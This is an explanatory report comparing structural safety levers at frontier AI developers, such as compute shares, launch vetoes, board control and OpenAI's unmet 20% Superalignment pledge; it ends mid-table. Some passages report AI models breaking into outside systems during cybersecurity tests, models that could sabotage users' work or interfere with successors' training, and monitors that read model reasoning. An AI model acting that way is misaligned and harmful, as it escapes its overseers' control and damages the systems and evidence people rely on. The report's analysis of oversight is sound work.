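# Comparing structural levers for safety at frontier AI developers

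## How a frontier developer decides to train, use and release a model

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are the best-known Western examples. They spend heavily on computing power, sell products built on their models and compete to release the next one. The models also carry risks for people outside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, plans for models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and for models that might sabotage the work of the people who rely on them. More testing, stronger safeguards or a later release can reduce such risks, but each takes time or money.

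A structural lever is a standing rule about money, authority, pay or control that changes decisions no matter who holds the job. Frontier developers have five main candidates. A company can protect a budget for safety work and reserve a fraction of its computing capacity for it (a compute share). It can give a named person or body the power to stop a launch (a veto right). It can tie executives' pay to risk outcomes. It can change who sits on its board and who chooses them. It can also shield its research from pressure to bring in revenue.

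### Why reformers start with structure

A chief executive who worries about safety may hold back a risky model, but their successor may not. A rule that every launch needs a second signature, from someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch, still applies when the chief executive changes. Training courses, values statements and appeals to culture address what employees know and care about, but not who makes decisions or who benefits from them.

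Reformers who favour structural levers start from the premise that incentives and decision rights shape how people behave around risk, and that culture follows. The Australian sociologist Hopkins argues in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that "hearts and minds" campaigns seldom change an organisation's culture, because its real source is the organisation's structure. He holds that decentralised structures let profit and production take precedence over safety. On the book's first page, he writes that structure determines culture "to a large extent", which leaves room for other causes (quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog, *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, 2019).

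In *Culture follows structure*, Baker (2026) makes a similar case about health care. Ted Baker chairs England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body and was previously the country's chief inspector of hospitals. He writes that inquiries over the past thirty years have called for cultural change, and the same failures have come back, sometimes in the same organisations. He uses "structural conditions" to mean the formal systems around the work: who is responsible for what, how the organisation finds and manages risks, and what it rewards or punishes in practice. In his view, staff who keep quiet under bad conditions are adapting rationally to them.

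Baker's argument rests on experienced judgement more than proof. He draws on visits to hundreds of health-service organisations, without a comparison that would isolate the effect of structure. His list of structural features also includes leaders who ask hard questions, which many people would call culture. Causation could also run the other way, since a company that already cares about safety is more likely to adopt costly rules. And in his best examples, aviation, nuclear power and rail, regulators made the safety structures compulsory, whereas an AI company can usually change rules it wrote itself.

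Corporate law provides a separate reason to look at structure. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, point out that where safety and profit conflict, American corporate law generally favours returns to shareholders, above all in Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate. Courts give directors considerable leeway to weigh social risks, but legal and informal norms still push managers towards profit. Much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people who own no shares. Several developers have responded by changing their corporate form.

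### Who owns and runs the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think this status achieves little by itself, because a company can use the public purpose as a pretext and the law does little to prevent that. They put more weight on who holds power over the board, which differs between the two companies.

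**OpenAI.** The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the business. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the Foundation owns only 26% of the equity but can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Sam Altman is chief executive. This structure dates from October 2025, so older descriptions of OpenAI, which include capped investor returns, no longer apply. Companies owned by foundations are common in Denmark, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the research on them as mixed but fairly positive, with financial performance generally about as good as that of ordinary firms and often somewhat less risk. Few of those firms have probably faced capital needs as large as those of AI.

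**Anthropic.** The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. The shares began trading on November 19, 2026.

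**Google DeepMind and Meta.** Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. Koray Kavukcuoglu has led it since August 2026 and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and previous leader, became its chair and gave up day-to-day operations. Kavukcuoglu oversees both frontier research and a consumer product, the Gemini app. Meta also develops its models inside a publicly traded company, under its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Such a division has no outside shareholders of its own and depends on its parent for its budget.

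**SpaceXAI.** Elon Musk merged his AI company, xAI, into his rocket company, SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (Parekh, 2026) puts Musk's share of the votes at about 84%. A merger with the carmaker Tesla, now under negotiation, could lower it to about 74%. With either share, Musk could win an ordinary shareholder vote alone, so an internal safety rule is likely to last only as long as he supports it.

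### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking model capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. It usually sets a series of thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches one, the company must have certain protections in place, such as filters that block harmful requests, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model.

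Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company then committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that approach in a February 2026 rewrite, reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. It now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of competitors from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) later clarified in its log of changes that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, though this is much weaker than a commitment to pause. The version in force since July 2026 is the ninth in less than three years, although the board must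 approve each change after consulting the Trust.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, welcomed that version's attention to misaligned models used inside the company. It objected that OpenAI had mostly not specified how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the document fell short of a real commitment. OpenAI (2026) has since added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and was preparing a new version of it in August 2026.

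A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to devise a new one. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the next version's card part by part. That card also covers influence campaigns and attempts to hijack the model with hidden instructions.

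A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, after it has made its decisions about training and internal use. Anthropic therefore also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports assess its deployed models together with some that only its staff can use, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

### From computing power to release

A model usually passes through six steps, though they overlap. The published policies name a decision-maker mainly for the last two. The entries for the earlier steps are inferences from how such companies normally divide their work.

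| Step | Who usually decides | Who pays for delay | Levers that act here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation | Chief executive, with research and product heads | Teams that lose capacity | Compute shares; separation of research from revenue |
| Training | Research leaders; chief executive for the largest runs | Researchers first, product teams later | Veto rights, if they reach training; separation of research from revenue |
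| Internal use | Research and engineering managers | Staff who would work faster with the model | Veto rights, if they cover internal use; pay tied to risk |
| Evaluation | Testing and safety teams, within a launch timetable | Product teams waiting for results | Safety budgets and compute shares |
| Safety review | Advisory group or risk officer, then the chief executive | Product and sales teams | Veto rights; pay tied to risk |
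| Release | Chief executive | The company, its shareholders and its customers | Veto rights; board composition; pay tied to risk |

Compute allocation comes first because chips are scarce, and a chip running a safety experiment cannot serve a customer or train the next model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer carries out its framework and is responsible for seeing that the work gets sufficient resources. The company concedes that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of sales at its third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.8 billion. Anthropic needs fast growth to pay for these commitments, and growth depends on releasing models that customers want.

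Training has two broad phases. The model first learns patterns from a huge body of text and other data, and then practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, a method called reinforcement learning. A company can stop training at this stage. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model got into outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. No customer was waiting for that run, so the pause first affected OpenAI's own research schedule. The pause is good evidence that a leading developer can delay training when it wants to. It is much weaker evidence of any standing rule for when to pause, because it followed an embarrassing incident.

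Employees often start using a model long before the public can. Anthropic treats this as a separate risk because a misaligned model in wide use inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about whether they are safe. Its policy relies heavily on disclosure after the fact. If the company determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of this kind, or from automated AI research, than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must then discuss how it decided to deploy the model internally. Delaying internal use mostly hurts the company's own researchers, probably including those who work on safety, so few people may support a required check before internal use.

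Evaluation means testing what the model can do and how it behaves. Outside groups sometimes take part, as the research organisation METR did with Claude Fable 5.1. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own record and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts. Skipping those techniques can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. Results have also become harder to interpret. By February 2026 the company had reported that deciding a model had not reached its threshold for automated AI research took more subjective judgement than it would like. When results are less conclusive, decisions depend more on who interprets them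 and what that person stands to gain.

The results then go to a launch gate, a review that a model must pass before release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that studies one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can reject the advice. A committee of the Foundation's board oversees these decisions and can halt a release. Under Anthropic's similar procedure for Risk Reports, staff experts draft the assessment, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. The board and the Trust are normally told afterwards, but their explicit approval is required when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors' models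 make the added risk small.

A developer can also release a model in a restricted form, rather than choosing only between full release and none. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in November 2026 the company released one underlying model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. Options like these make caution easier, because a reviewer can ask for a restricted version instead of blocking the product. Developers still face pressure to ship. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's change of leadership at DeepMind came after model delays and a string of senior departures. This does not prove that the delays caused the change, but an executive at another company who is considering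 another month of tests will probably have noticed the sequence.

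## How to compare safety levers

A developer might adopt a safety lever because it wants to be stopped from doing something dangerous, or because the lever looks good in a policy document. Telling these cases apart requires criteria that apply to levers as different as research budgets and vetoes.

### Four criteria

The most important criterion is how often a lever changes what a company does, such as by leading it to hold back a model, restrict access to it or add a safeguard. Counting vetoes is a poor way to measure this. A committee that has never stopped a launch may be useless, or product teams may fix problems early because they expect it to object.

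Verifiability from outside is how well someone who does not work at the company can check that the lever exists and is used. For example, anyone can read in Anthropic's share registration statement who elects its directors, but hardly any outsiders can tell whether a safety team received the computing capacity that its managers promised.

Resistance to workarounds is how hard it is to comply with the wording of a rule while avoiding its effect. For example, if a launch gate covers only new models, a manager can avoid review by calling the next model an update.

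Durability is a lever's chance of surviving a new chief executive, a new owner or a bad year in the market. Anthropic rewrote its commitment to pause less than two and a half years after making it. At SpaceXAI, one shareholder can outvote all the others.

The criteria conflict. A fixed number, such as 20% of computing capacity, is easy to check but also easy to game, since managers can relabel product work as safety work. A reviewer's free judgement is harder to game but much harder to check. Strong levers also attract opposition, because executives have more reason to abolish a committee that constrains them. Effect on decisions should carry the most weight, because a rule that changes no decisions is worth nothing, even if it is lasting and visible. A lever that outsiders cannot verify may still work, though competitors and regulators have little reason to rely on it.

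### A chain with four links

Vetoes, board powers and pay tied to risk matter most when someone is about to make a dangerous decision, such as releasing a model that could help build a weapon. Four things must then happen in order. Someone notices the danger, the warning reaches a person with the authority to act, that person uses the lever, and the decision holds against any override (a decision by someone more senior to go ahead anyway). The chance that the lever works is the product of four probabilities:

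P(works) = P(noticed) × P(reported, if noticed) × P(used, if reported) × P(holds, if used)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the multiplication is correct even if the steps influence one another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's staff notice 80% of dangers and report 70% of those upward. The person in charge acts on half of the reports, and 60% of those decisions hold. The result is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168, so the company stops about one dangerous decision in six, although no single link looks hopeless. Perfecting one link at a time gives these results:

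| Change to the invented example | Chance that the lever works |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.168 |
| Staff notice every danger (0.8 becomes 1) | 0.210 |
| Every warning reaches someone with authority (0.7 becomes 1) | 0.240 |
| Every decision to stop holds (0.6 becomes 1) | 0.280 |
| The person in charge always acts (0.5 becomes 1) | 0.336 |

Fixing the weakest link helps most, but even a reviewer who never hesitates to veto stops only a third of the dangerous decisions. If that reviewer's vetoes also always held, the share would rise only to 56%, because the reviewer would not hear about the other dangers.

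In 2024, OpenAI's board had strong formal power but a weak reporting link, according to Caputo (2024) in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*. The board could overrule management on safety, but it relied for information on the team that tested models for dangerous capabilities and on the Safety Advisory Group above that team. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and OpenAI's framework gave members no protection against removal. The board therefore got its information from groups controlled by the executive it had to check. Caputo proposes that the board ratify these appointments, that members be protected against removal, and that the company set aside money for their work that does not depend on its growth. These changes would strengthen reporting without changing the board's veto.

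In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days he was reinstated and a new board replaced the one that had dismissed him. The dispute was not about a particular launch, so it is indirect evidence about launch vetoes, but it shows that a board can use its greatest formal power and still fail to make the decision hold.

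Average figures for each link can mislead. In another invented company, half of all launches are calm, with every link at 0.9, and half are rushed, with every link at 0.3. Each link averages 0.6, but the company stops about 66% of dangerous decisions in the calm launches and fewer than 1% in the rushed ones. Dangerous decisions probably cluster in the rushed launches, so evidence of how a lever performs under commercial pressure is far more useful than evidence from quiet periods.

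The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who blocked every model would get a perfect score for using the lever, but the company would soon take away their power to block models.

### Why budgets fit the chain less well

Funding and compute for safety research seldom affect only one decision. A team may spend two years developing a method for detecting deception in models, which evaluators can then use on every later model. This improves the noticing link for each of those models, but only after a delay. Research can also make models less dangerous to begin with, but the chain doesn't count this benefit because it starts with a danger already present.

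A rough way to include this is to multiply the number of dangerous decisions by the chance that each one gets through. With ten dangerous decisions and the first example's 0.168 chance of stopping each one, about 8.3 get through. A reviewer who always acts would cut that to 6.6. If research instead prevents a quarter of the dangers and raises the chance of noticing the rest from 0.8 to 0.9, about 6.1 get through, slightly fewer than with the ideal reviewer. If research prevents only a tenth of the dangers, 7.3 get through, more than with the ideal reviewer. Which lever does better depends on how much danger a given amount of research removes, which is much harder to observe than a veto.

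Budgets can also fail without anyone deciding to make safety a lower priority, because a safety team can lose capacity a little at a time. An override, by contrast, is a decision that someone has to make on a particular day.

### Grading the evidence

Events at AI companies are the most direct evidence, but there are few of them and the companies control much of what becomes public. An event such as OpenAI's pause in training can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Failed vetoes are probably also overrepresented in the public record, because they often make the news while vetoes that work quietly do not.

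Studies of other industries are the best source for the size of a lever's effect, because they can compare hundreds of firms with and without it over many years. But their results are hard to apply to frontier AI developers. A bank's risk officer works under a regulator with legal powers, and a bad loan eventually appears in the accounts. A frontier developer may have neither a comparable regulator nor any past catastrophe to learn from. Reverse causation is a risk here too.

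Researchers use formal models to work out what follows from stated assumptions. These models can show that a lever would fail even if everyone behaved as its designers hoped, but they can't give realistic effect sizes without measured inputs. For example, the chain above shows that a perfect veto cannot make up for poor reporting, but the figure of 0.168 doesn't describe any actual company.

Expert opinion is the weakest evidence of a lever's effect, though experts who have worked inside developers may know which rules people ignore. High confidence in a lever requires both a good comparison across firms in other industries and events at AI companies that point the same way. Either kind of evidence alone, with a plausible mechanism, supports moderate confidence. A case built only on models and opinion supports low confidence, however many experts agree.

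### What expert surveys measure

The most prominent survey of views on AI companies' safety practices is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, conducted in spring 2023. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

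They agreed with nearly everything. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a given statement and 4.6% disagreed, and the mean score was 1.39. Risk assessment before deployment came out near the top, at 1.9. Notifying other AI companies before deploying a powerful model came last, at 0.4, which is still positive. Several statements bear on structural levers:

| Practice | Mean score (−2 to 2) |
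|---|---|
| A significant fraction of employees work on safety rather than capabilities | 1.7 |
| Pause development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.6 |
| Board risk committee | 1.4 |
| Chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Outside audits of governance | 1.3 |
| Treat model updates much like new models | 1.1 |
| Treat internal use much like outside release | 1.0 |

At the time, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any leading developer had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. The two lowest-scoring rules in the table would close obvious gaps in a launch gate. Employees of AI companies gave higher scores overall (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people in civil society (1.36). They scored pausing, which could cost their employers a great deal, lower than other respondents did (1.4 against 1.9), though with so few people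 this difference was not statistically significant.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two reviewers to assess the survey. Both rated it highly but saw important limits (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*). More than 40% of the respondents worked at AI companies, and some of the 50 statements described what those companies already did or planned to do. The evaluation's most important criticism for comparing levers is that the statements mostly captured agreement in principle. Respondents never had to say whether they would still want outside audits if these significantly delayed a product.

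Someone can sincerely agree that a company should have a chief risk officer while expecting the officer to change almost nothing. The statement covers both an officer who can halt a launch and one who only writes memos, so its score of 1.4 doesn't distinguish between them. Schuett and colleagues concede that abstract wording probably raised agreement, and they did not ask for reasons. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes to complete the survey, or roughly 15 seconds a statement, which is enough time to register approval but not to estimate an effect. A more useful survey would describe a particular model with a worrying test result and ask how likely the company is to delay its release, first with a given lever in place and then without it.

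The newer surveys do not quite do this either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years (for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses) at 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. Asking for probabilities with and without action is better than asking for agreement. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts undefined, so each expert may have imagined a different package, and nobody can attribute any part of the drop to a particular lever, such as a board committee or a compute share. They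 also describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2026), seven other experts gave the companies themselves letter grades, using 37 indicators of responsible conduct. A good grade may result from an effective lever, or the company may simply be careful and would have behaved well without it.

### Whether internal levers matter

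This effort is misplaced if the real constraints on developers come from elsewhere. Many people think they come mainly from law. Saeri and colleagues give the economic reason: a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors, while most of the benefit goes to society. Competition therefore gives even a well-organised company a motive to weaken its own rules. Enforcement and liability counter that motive in other dangerous industries, but AI so far has little of either. Wheeler (2026) takes the same position in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

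Internal levers might even do harm if they make law less likely. Caputo recalls that OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley argued for self-regulation when they opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, and that the governor vetoed it in 2024 partly on those grounds. The companies now ask for regulation, but *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed statements by five of them and found varied proposals without clear rules. The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies' requests, including immunity from laws against collusion and a ban on state rules, would free AI from existing law.

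Liability is another possible lever. If victims can sue, the fear of a large judgment or settlement gives a developer a financial reason to take care, as an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains. Some opponents of regulation now present liability as a substitute for it. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but not as a substitute, since someone must still decide how the law applies to AI.

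Law and liability depend largely on companies' internal practices. A court can punish a developer for ignoring a known danger only if someone noticed the danger and left a record. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) argues that secrecy about safety measures, testing and governance already makes liability hard to establish. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) adds that courts are slow and that most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) analyses a policy option that would give companies immunity from some claims in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. This would in effect use legal protection to encourage better internal practice.

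Legislation may also come late. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. They ranked mandatory audits and standards among the least promising options, and voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks among the most promising.

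The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Governments have since moved faster than that forecast suggested. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This weakens the argument that internal levers matter because law is absent. But restrictions on release come after a model has been trained and used internally, and during those stages the company's own rules may be the only ones that apply in time.

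Another objection is that the character of leaders matters more than structure. On this view, a safety veto is unnecessary when the chief executive cares about safety, and a chief executive who doesn't care will find a way around it. Altman's return in 2023 and Musk's control of SpaceXAI fit this view. But outsiders can hardly check a leader's character, and it may change once the company owes hundreds of billions of dollars for chips. Structure also affects who leads a company, because it determines who appoints and dismisses the chief executive. A cautious chief executive can give a safety body independent appointments and funding, which a less cautious successor would have to remove openly.

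Law has a stronger claim to come first than internal rules do. Caputo wants stronger internal safety teams but considers democratic oversight a better safeguard than self-regulation, and thinks some outside regulation is necessary in any case. The people who control a company can ultimately change or ignore its internal rules unless a law, a charter or an independent owner prevents them. Who can repeal a lever therefore matters almost as much as what it permits.

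## Protected safety budgets and compute shares

A protected budget can pay for safety staff, outside testers and equipment, but a safety team with money may still find no chips to buy, so chips need their own rule, the compute share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), quotes Anthropic's registration statement on this point. Anthropic contracts for most of its capacity years ahead, runs it as "a single, fungible pool" for research, customers and internal use, and has historically had less capacity than customers wanted.

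### How a reserved share works

A promise of "10% of compute for safety" means little until the company defines safety. The word can cover research into controlling future models, tests for dangerous knowledge before a launch, filters on customers' requests and monitoring of AI agents inside the company. Filters protect current products, while research may help only with future models. A company that counts them all as safety can report a large share while doing very little research.

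The share of compute that a company reports for safety research depends on which total it uses. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for customers and 50 for research and development, including 3 for safety research. It can truthfully report that safety research gets 3% of its compute, or 6% of its research and development compute.

Fast growth also makes it important how often the safety share is calculated and over what period it is averaged. Gan calculates from the registration statement that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. If a company's capacity quadruples every year, a fixed block of chips that makes up 20% of the total today will make up 5% after one year and just over 1% after two, even if the company takes none of them away. This example is on the fast side, because Anthropic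 was among the fastest-growing developers and spending is not the same as capacity, but slower growth has the same effect later. Reserving a share of current capacity, recalculated every quarter, avoids the problem. The averaging period should also be short. A company that has a whole year to reach its target can give safety researchers very little compute in the months before a launch and make up the shortfall afterwards, when their results come too late for that model.

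Whoever schedules the chips can also weaken a compute reserve without changing its percentage. A large experiment may need thousands of the newest chips at once for a week, and it could not run on the same number of chip-hours spread over nights and older machines.

The rule should also specify who can lend out and reclaim the safety team's chips. The team will not need its whole share every day, and idle chips waste money, so it makes sense to lend them out. The reserve is well protected if the head of safety decides when to lend the chips and can recall them at short notice, but poorly protected if the head of research can reclaim them whenever a product is late. A well-protected reserve also gives testers capacity for extra work if someone delays a launch.

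### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for the problem. It described the team as the company's main research bet and said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute.

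The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's compute. On a podcast that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described it as 20% of the compute "secured so far".

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune days later, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" capacity, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research,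 passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2%.

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of it in the final year. On that last reading, nobody can show that OpenAI broke the pledge until July 2027, three years after it disbanded the team that was meant to use the compute.

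OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Later in 2024 it told US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was still honoring the commitment. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said it expected other teams to contribute. But the announcement dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts all its safety work towards the 20%, it is counting more than it originally said it would. It has not published figures that show whether it met even the broader commitment.

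The evidence that the team received far less than a fifth is fairly strong. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they agreed on this point, and Leike wrote publicly when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported, while one said it had existed from the start. The sources also said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its compute allocation, and he never returned to work after that November.

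OpenAI's pledge therefore lacked most of what would have made it a structural lever. It set no schedule, and the executives who refused the team's requests for compute also had other research to supply. The team's access depended on one man's standing, which a fixed rule is supposed to prevent. A team of about 25 people might have struggled to use a fifth of the company's 2023 capacity well. That would be a fair reason to build up slowly, but it would not explain why managers refused requests from a team far below its promised share.

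### What the 2026 figures measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 17, 2026) proposes that the public should be able to see how developers divide their compute, and gives figures for Anthropic itself. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. AI-driven research and development took about 12%. Anthropic also discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents, but did not commit to a minimum.

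The 6% figure is rough. Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and that Anthropic normally plans and assesses its compute as a whole rather than by individual workload. One large training run that week could have halved the safety share even if no safety experiment was cancelled. The figure also excludes compute used to serve customers. If research and development takes between half and three quarters of Anthropic's compute, the safety share is between 3% and 4.5% of the total.

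Anthropic also cautioned, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not measure the company's whole safety effort. This is reasonable, since a researcher who studies why a small model deceives its users may need years of salary but very few chips. A rule about compute alone would therefore favour the safety research that uses the most compute.

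In August 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems during tests, OpenAI reported that its new safety monitoring used compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varied a good deal between workloads. Inference is running a model, as opposed to training it. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and every use with tools of Astra, a stronger unreleased model. Much of the added compute runs software that reads the model's step-by-step reasoning and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not charge customers for the monitoring and did not disclose how much of its total compute it now monitors.

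This 20% has nothing to do with the 20% of 2023, but the two are easy to confuse, and a company could use one to make the other look better. Take an invented firm that uses 100 units of compute, 3 of them for safety research. It starts monitoring 50 units of inference at an overhead of 20%, which requires 10 more units, and it buys them. Its accounts change like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
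| Safety research | 3 | 3 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 10 |
| Total compute | 100 | 110 |
| Reported safety share | 3% | 11.8% |
| Safety research alone | 3% | 2.7% |

The firm's reported share has almost quadrupled, though it does no more safety research than before. If it had promised 10% for "safety", it would now be keeping that promise.

The monitoring is still worth having because it raises the chance that someone notices a model misbehaving. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. But monitoring grows automatically as the company uses its models more, while research grows only if someone decides to fund it. A minimum share therefore needs a separate budget line for research, or a company that uses its models heavily will meet the minimum through monitoring alone.

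### Proposals for a minimum share

Several people outside the companies want to make it compulsory to reserve a share of compute for safety. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to help build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of domestic proposals aimed at minimising existential risk. In it, pacing means controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed. According to Gan's summary, the plan would set minimum compute shares for transparent safety research and for customers, restrict which model a company may use for its own research, and put a monthly ceiling on risk.

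Reserving a minimum share of compute for customers slows capability research, because chips that serve customers are not training a more dangerous model. The company can still earn money from those chips. This works only if there is enough customer demand to use the extra supply.

Gan also cites a 2024 article in Science by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. No government in the United States has adopted anything like this. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal control teams, independent auditors and oversight by a board committee, but Gan points out that it reserves no compute for safety research.

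The figures in circulation measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | As a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
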